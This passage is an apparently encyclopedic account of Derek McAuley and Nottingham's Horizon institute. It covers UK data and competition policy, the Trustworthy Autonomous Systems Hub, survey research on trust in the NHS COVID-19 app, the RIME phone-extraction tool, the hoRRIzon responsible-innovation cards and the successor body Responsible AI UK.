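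Much of their advice was to enforce existing laws and standards. Smart smoke alarms that depend on mains power and a cloud service, for example, do not meet British Standards. They also wanted every internet-connected device sold in Britain to have password protection, authentication and encryption. The narrower law that followed has, since April 2024, banned easily guessed default passwords and made companies say how long they will supply security updates, but it does not require encryption.

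McAuley and colleagues also opposed the government's plans to weaken accountability in data protection law and drop compulsory impact assessments. In its June 2022 reply to the consultation, the government said it would still remove the assessments. Its bill failed to pass before the 2024 election, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 kept the assessments.

That Act did relax the rules on automated decisions. Previously, companies generally needed a person's explicit consent, a contract or specific legal authority to let software alone make a decision with serious effects, such as refusing a loan. They can now do this more freely, except with sensitive data such as health records. They must still tell the person about the decision and let them challenge it and ask for a human to intervene.

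### The Furman panel

McAuley had a more direct route into policy through the Digital Competition Expert Panel, which the Chancellor appointed in 2018. Jason Furman, formerly President Obama's chief economist, chaired the panel, and McAuley was the only computer scientist among its five members. The panel published a joint report, *Unlocking digital competition*, in March 2019, so McAuley's ideas can't be separated from the other members'.

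The panel argued that digital markets tend to "tip" towards one or two companies, partly because of data. A search engine with many users can record which results they click on, use this to improve its rankings and so attract more users. A new rival has too few searches to learn from, even if its software is better. Personal data can also keep people on a service, because someone who leaves a social network may lose years of photographs and contacts.

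The panel proposed a digital markets unit instead of breaking up the companies. The unit would set a code of conduct for the most powerful firms, help people move their data to competitors and, where necessary, make firms share data with rivals. Horizon had treated data portability as a way to give people control, whereas the panel treated it as a way to increase competition. These aims can conflict, because a rival that receives more data about people may compete better but leave them with less privacy.

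The government accepted the panel's six strategic recommendations in its 2020 Budget. By then the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) was studying online platforms and advertising, as the panel had recommended. McAuley and Jiahong Chen responded to the CMA's interim findings, and its final report mentioned Horizon's doubts about the impartiality of consumer tests run by search engines. Horizon also says that its evidence to a later consultation "resulted in" the government's published response, but this is a less clear example of influence because the government would normally have published one anyway.

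The Digital Markets Unit opened within the CMA in April 2021 without new powers. Parliament granted those powers in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, and they took effect in January 2025. In October 2025 the CMA gave Google "strategic market status" in general search, and then gave Apple and Google the same status for their mobile platforms. The status allows the CMA to set rules for each company's conduct. In January 2026 it proposed rules for Google's search service, including one that would let publishers keep their material out of Google's AI summaries.

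The government did not adopt the panel's proposal that the CMA, when judging a merger, should weigh the size of the possible harm as well as its likelihood. That test would have made it easier to stop a dominant firm from buying a small but promising rival.

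## Trustworthy autonomous systems and responsible research, 2020–2026

In UnBias and ReEnTrust, Horizon's researchers had mostly studied software that ranks, recommends or scores. From 2020 several of them also worked in a national programme on autonomous systems, which sense their surroundings, adapt and make decisions with little or no human control. Examples include driverless cars and programs that refuse loans without anyone checking the decision.

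### The TAS Hub

UKRI put £33 million into the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) programme, including £12 million for a central hub. Sarvapali (Gopal) Ramchurn of the University of Southampton led the TAS Hub, with Nottingham and King's College London as partner universities. The University of Nottingham's *Nottingham experts join drive to develop Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes McAuley as "project lead at the University of Nottingham", so he led Nottingham's part of the hub.

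The hub started work in September 2020 to coordinate seven research groups, or "nodes", each of which would study one obstacle to the use of autonomous systems, such as poor security. According to Horizon's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub*, the hub also had its own research programme, a training programme, and one for working with the public, government and industry. More than 60 organisations signed up as partners, including the BBC, BAE Systems, Shell and Unilever.

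### Trustworthiness and trust

A system is trustworthy if it deserves trust, whether or not anyone trusts it. Trust is an attitude that varies from person to person and can change after one bad experience. *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from Responsible Ai UK, the programme that later took over much of the hub's work, uses a definition from the standards body ISO, which describes trustworthiness as the ability to meet people's expectations in a way that others can verify and measure.

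How much someone trusts a system is not a reliable measure of whether it is trustworthy. A man who needs lifting out of bed might fear a care robot that has passed every safety test and trust another for its soothing voice, even though its grip sometimes fails. Usage figures are no better as a measure. The white paper notes that people often cite "engagement" as a sign of trustworthiness, although engagement is weak evidence of fairness or accountability. Someone may use a benefits website every week because there is no other way to claim.

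When the hub was announced, McAuley cited robot care workers and automated credit scoring, and called for research to ensure that such systems "are built in ways that engender trust", because "only with adoption can they deliver the associated benefits to society".

Adopting an autonomous system brings its harms as well as its benefits. A care robot can help people, but it can also drop them, so adoption is worth encouraging only when the system is good enough. If the goal is to increase trust, a company can meet it with advertising or a soothing voice instead of improving the robot's grip. The philosopher Onora O'Neill had made a general form of this objection years earlier, arguing that the aim should be to trust the trustworthy, not simply to have more trust.

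In credit scoring, the lender decides whether to adopt the software, but the score affects the applicant whether or not she trusts it. Widespread adoption would show that lenders found the software useful, but not that it treated applicants fairly.

McAuley's phrase "built in ways" suggests that he had better design in mind, not better advertising. The hub was more explicit about its aim, which was for systems to be "trustworthy in principle, and trusted in practice". According to Horizon's description of the hub, trustworthiness is judged by systematic assurance and certification, and trust by the views of users, industry and the public. This answers most of the objection, since a robot with a weak grip would fail its inspection however much people liked it.

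It does not settle what to do about a system that passes inspection but that people still don't want. Horizon's description opens with genetically modified crops and fracking, two cases where public opinion had "dramatic effects on industrial sectors". This suggests that the hub's planners saw distrust partly as a commercial risk. But the man in the care home may prefer a human carer, in which case a safer robot would not change his mind. The hub's work with the public gave people like him a chance to say so, but if the aim is for systems to be "trusted in practice", his refusal would still count as a failure.

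### The NHS COVID-19 app

In the University of Southampton's *Southampton based hub to lead UK research on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, Ramchurn gave a virus-tracing app as an example of a system that would test people's trust. The NHS released one on 24 September 2020. Phones running the app detected each other by Bluetooth, and if someone tested positive, the app automatically told their recent close contacts to self-isolate. The phones did the matching themselves instead of sending everyone's contacts to a central database. The Databox team had favoured the same decentralised approach for household data.

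McAuley's argument about adoption fits this app much better than it fits credit scoring, because the app can register an encounter only if both people have it. If half the population has the app and people mix at random, both people will have it in only a quarter of encounters.

McAuley was the last-named author of two papers on the NHS COVID-19 app, both led by Liz Dowthwaite, a social psychologist at Horizon. *Public Adoption of and Trust in the NHS COVID-19 Contact Tracing App* (Dowthwaite, Fischer and colleagues, 2021) reported an online survey of 1,001 people aged 16 to 75, which the polling company Ipsos MORI ran for the researchers from 11 to 21 December 2020. Respondents were chosen to match the British population by age, gender and region. *The relationship between trust and attitudes towards the COVID-19 digital contact-tracing app* (Dowthwaite, Wagner and colleagues, 2022) further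 analysed the same survey and added 12 interviews from August 2020, before the app came out.

The researchers measured trust by asking people to rate their agreement with eight statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and averaging the ratings. Six statements were about the app, for example that it stored data securely. The other two were about whether other people would download it and follow its instructions.

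| Respondents | Number | Share of all 1,001 | Average trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the app | 490 | 49.0% | 3.89 |
| Intended to download it | 128 | 12.8% | 3.77 |
| Had deleted it | 81 | 8.1% | 3.24 |
| Did not intend to download it | 264 | 26.4% | 2.78 |
| Had not heard of it | 38 | 3.8% | not given |

People who trusted the app were more likely to have it, but this does not show that trust made them download it. Someone who had refused the app for another reason might then have rated it poorly to justify the decision.

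Among those who did not intend to download the decentralised app, 39.8% said they did not want to be tracked, 30.3% thought it would not work and 27.3% did not trust the people who built it. Better explanations might persuade anyone in the first group who misunderstood the app, but others may have understood it and objected anyway.

People who trusted the app more also tended to have more trust in the institutions behind it. The correlation was 0.53 for trust in the government, which an app's designers can do little to change, and 0.47 for trust in the NHS (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

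By contrast, trust in the app had almost no correlation with having downloaded it for a job (0.15) or to check into venues (0.17). This supports the objection to measuring trust by adoption, because people also adopt what they need to keep a job or enter a pub.

Of the 699 respondents who had the app, had deleted it or intended to download it, only 19.5% knew that the app alone decided to send notifications to self-isolate, while 54.2% thought that humans and the app decided together. Even if everyone who answered correctly had the app, they would make up only 28% of the users surveyed. Yet users generally agreed that they understood the app, averaging 3.99 out of 5. Before the release, one interviewee had said that an instruction from a person would carry more weight, because the person "must have checked everything". Some users may have trusted the app because they wrongly believed that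 a person checked its decisions.

Of the 66 users who had received the app's instruction to self-isolate, 45% said they had followed it entirely. Among users who had not received it, 71% said they would follow it entirely. These were different people, so the gap does not show that anyone failed to do what they had intended, but it is a reason not to rely on stated intentions.

The deletion rate was 13.9% among respondents from Black, Asian and minority ethnic groups and 7.4% among white respondents. Respondents from minority ethnic groups also felt more strongly that they had no choice about downloading the app. They trusted the NHS slightly less than white respondents did but trusted technology companies and private contractors more, so they were not less trusting in general.

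The 2021 paper makes its figures for small groups look more precise than they are. It gives a margin of error of 11.8% to 16.0% for the 13.9% deletion rate, apparently calculated as if all 1,001 respondents were in the group. The group had 115 people, so the range should be about 8% to 20%. For the 66 people told to self-isolate, the paper gives 42.4% to 48.6%, but the range should be about 33% to 57%.

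The 2022 paper also goes beyond its evidence when it concludes that negative attitudes from before the release "persisted" and affected use. All 12 interviewees were willing to download an app, and the researchers did not follow them up. Ten had degrees. The survey left out everyone over 75, the people at greatest risk from the virus.

### Police extraction of data from phones

McAuley's other project on trust concerned a system police use to copy data from phones. When investigating a crime, they often copy data from the phone of a suspect, a witness or the person who reported it, and the owner may have little choice. Until recently police commonly copied everything, which created backlogs, exposed the private lives of owners and their friends, and could leave a victim without a phone for months. Some victims withdrew their complaints or never made one.

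The College of Policing's *Trustworthy and useful tools for mobile phone extraction* lists Helena Webb, McAuley, Dowthwaite and Anna-Maria Piskopani as principal researchers on a project that ran from April 2023 to July 2024. Webb, a social scientist, led the project. The team reviewed the law, interviewed people across the criminal justice system and worked with the companies Telemarq and Hargs Solutions on an open-source tool called RIME (Responsible Investigation of Mobile Environments).

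Webb, Dowthwaite and Piskopani explained the tool in the Living With AI Podcast's episode of the same name, which the hub recorded in April 2024. McAuley did not take part. RIME lets an officer copy selected data instead of the whole phone. If a woman reports an assault by a colleague, the officer might copy only the messages between them from the two weeks around the assault, and not ten years of photographs. The tool can then show which words come up most often and put people's movements on a timeline.

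It can also replace names with pseudonyms. A friend who appears in the messages gets the same pseudonym each time, so the officer can follow the conversation without knowing who she is. An index links the pseudonym to her real name, which the officer can recover if she becomes relevant to the case. A message about her job and her street may still identify her.

Selective copying also leaves out messages from outside the two weeks, which might help to clear the suspect, and somebody has to decide what is relevant before seeing it. Piskopani, a legal scholar, said that police should take what is necessary and proportionate, and keep a log of what they did. As with the Databox, the log would let others check afterwards whether the system had been used properly. Publishing the code similarly lets a defence lawyer have an expert check it for errors.

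The team reported that police, lawyers and members of the public responded well to RIME, and that some people who had said they would never hand over a phone became more willing once they heard about selective copying. However, many victim support groups were too busy to take part, and some people refused because they distrusted the police and saw the project as working with them. The team therefore probably heard too little from the people with the strongest objections.

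Webb also acknowledged that commercial products already did similar things to RIME, though she found them expensive and hard to use. She said Britain's police forces buy their technology separately and work in different ways, so no single tool would suit them all. By April 2024 the team had shown RIME to potential users but had not reported that any force had used it in an investigation.

### The hoRRIzon projects

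Responsible research and innovation (RRI) includes practices such as consulting the people a police tool will affect before finishing it. Horizon had long endorsed RRI, and from April 2021 it tried to make it a routine part of its projects through three successive projects of its own, called hoRRIzon.

Virginia Portillo, Chris Greenhalgh and Peter Craigon did much of this work, in a team that also included Webb, Dowthwaite, Piskopani, Elvira Perez Vallejos and Bernd Stahl. They worked with ORBIT, an organisation that promotes responsible research in computing. McAuley is not on the team list in Horizon's 2025 brochure, although the team counted as part of its impact three policy submissions that he co-signed.

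In the first project, which lasted a year, Horizon's academics, researchers and support staff described what helped or hindered them. They reported conflicting priorities, too little time and too few practical tools. Some did not know what their university or funder expected of them. Short projects were a particular problem. If recruiting the people a six-month project might affect takes four months, their advice arrives when the design is nearly finished.

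Horizon responded by setting aside time for staff to discuss these questions in facilitated sessions. The team also ran storytelling workshops, discussions on regulation, and training for the Horizon CDT's students. Its main product, first released in August 2022 and revised twice in 2023, was a deck of "Responsible Innovation Prompts and Practice Cards" that teams can use on a table or an online whiteboard.

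The cards follow the four steps that EPSRC recommends for responsible innovation: anticipate, reflect, engage and act. They combine these with headings such as purpose, people and product. For example, a team designing a tool to extract data from phones might first consider whom its work could affect, and realise that the messages it copies also belong to the phone owner's friends. On reflection, it might notice that all its advice so far has come from the police. It could then talk to a victims' group and add pseudonyms to the design. The cards are meant to start this conversation while changing the design is still practical.

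The cards can make up for a lack of practical tools, but a team with a deadline may still go through the deck in an afternoon and carry on as before. The important test is therefore whether teams change their work afterwards, and there is little evidence on this.

By October 2025 the team had given out more than 350 decks in Europe, the Americas, India and Australia, and people had used them at over 50 events. Participants' comments were favourable. One had never heard of responsible innovation before the exercise and now saw it as a "useful resource for my future projects", which suggests that the cards introduce newcomers to the idea. But Portillo's account of the three projects includes no example of a team that changed its research because of them. Comparing project plans before and after a session, and checking a year later which changes remained, would measure the cards' effect on research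 better than counting decks.

### The end of Horizon

By then Horizon was about to close. UKRI had already stopped running the digital economy theme, which had created Horizon, as a separate programme on 1 April 2022. The theme had lasted 14 years, with an average budget of £20 million a year. UKRI explained that researchers in many fields now worked with digital technologies, so it would build the theme's methods, such as involving users and combining disciplines, into its other funding.

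The decision ended the dedicated programme that had funded all three of Horizon's awards, though it did not single out Horizon. The third award continued until 7 December 2025, and Horizon did not get a fourth. Its researchers could still apply for project grants, as they had for years, but they lost the core grant, which had paid for things that project funders rarely cover, such as the protected time for RRI.

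McAuley had retired nearly two years earlier. He says on his website that he still works with the TAS Hub and RAi UK as a freelancer. The site lists a 2024 conference paper on phone extraction, with Piskopani as first author and McAuley as last, but no later talks or essays on AI. His 2020 statement on adoption is still a better guide to his views than anything the two programmes have published since.

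### RAi UK and Responsible Digital Futures

Responsible AI UK (RAi UK), which Ramchurn also leads, took over the responsible research activities that Horizon and the TAS Hub had set up together. It hosts an RRI toolkit, and Portillo became its coordinator for RRI and for equality, diversity and inclusion. In July 2024 Perez Vallejos became chair of its work on equity. That October, participants used the cards at an RAi UK event in Delhi for young women interested in AI.

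RAi UK's work in 2025 was broader than Horizon's had been. In April it held a workshop in London with the European Trustworthy AI Association, bringing together researchers, officials and companies from Britain, Europe and Canada. By November it had published white papers on AI in poorer countries, toolkits for checking AI systems, and trustworthy AI. It planned two more for December, on healthcare and education.

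The November paper identifies a problem that the hub's planners did not have to face in 2020. Engineers usually certify an autonomous system for a stated set of conditions. For example, they might test and approve a driverless shuttle for one route, in daylight, at up to 20 miles an hour. But a general-purpose AI model may draft a contract and then answer a medical question. Nobody can list all its uses in advance, so it is much harder to establish that the model is "trustworthy in principle".

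One approach that Responsible AI UK recommends in its paper comes from surgical robotics, where developers test a robot first without patients, then on a few, and then in larger randomised trials with close monitoring. They record failures as well as successes so that others can learn from them. This works well for a robot with one job, but a hospital or bank would have to repeat the testing for each use of a general-purpose model, and Responsible AI UK acknowledges that small organisations already struggle to pay for audits.

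The paper also acknowledges that moving the methods of projects like the TAS Hub into mainstream industry "remains a significant challenge", and that involving users in design is still the exception. It calls for more evidence on which ways of involving people work and whether they make AI more trustworthy. The lack of evidence is notable because Horizon's researchers had been involving people in design for 15 years.

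At Nottingham, Horizon's *Our Legacy* names the Responsible Digital Futures research group, led by Stahl, as the institute's successor. The group began during the second hoRRIzon project as a network for people who wanted digital technologies to be acceptable and sustainable from design to disposal. The School of Computer Science later recognised it as a research group. It continues Horizon's interest in responsible research, but Horizon's announcement mentions no core grant for the group.
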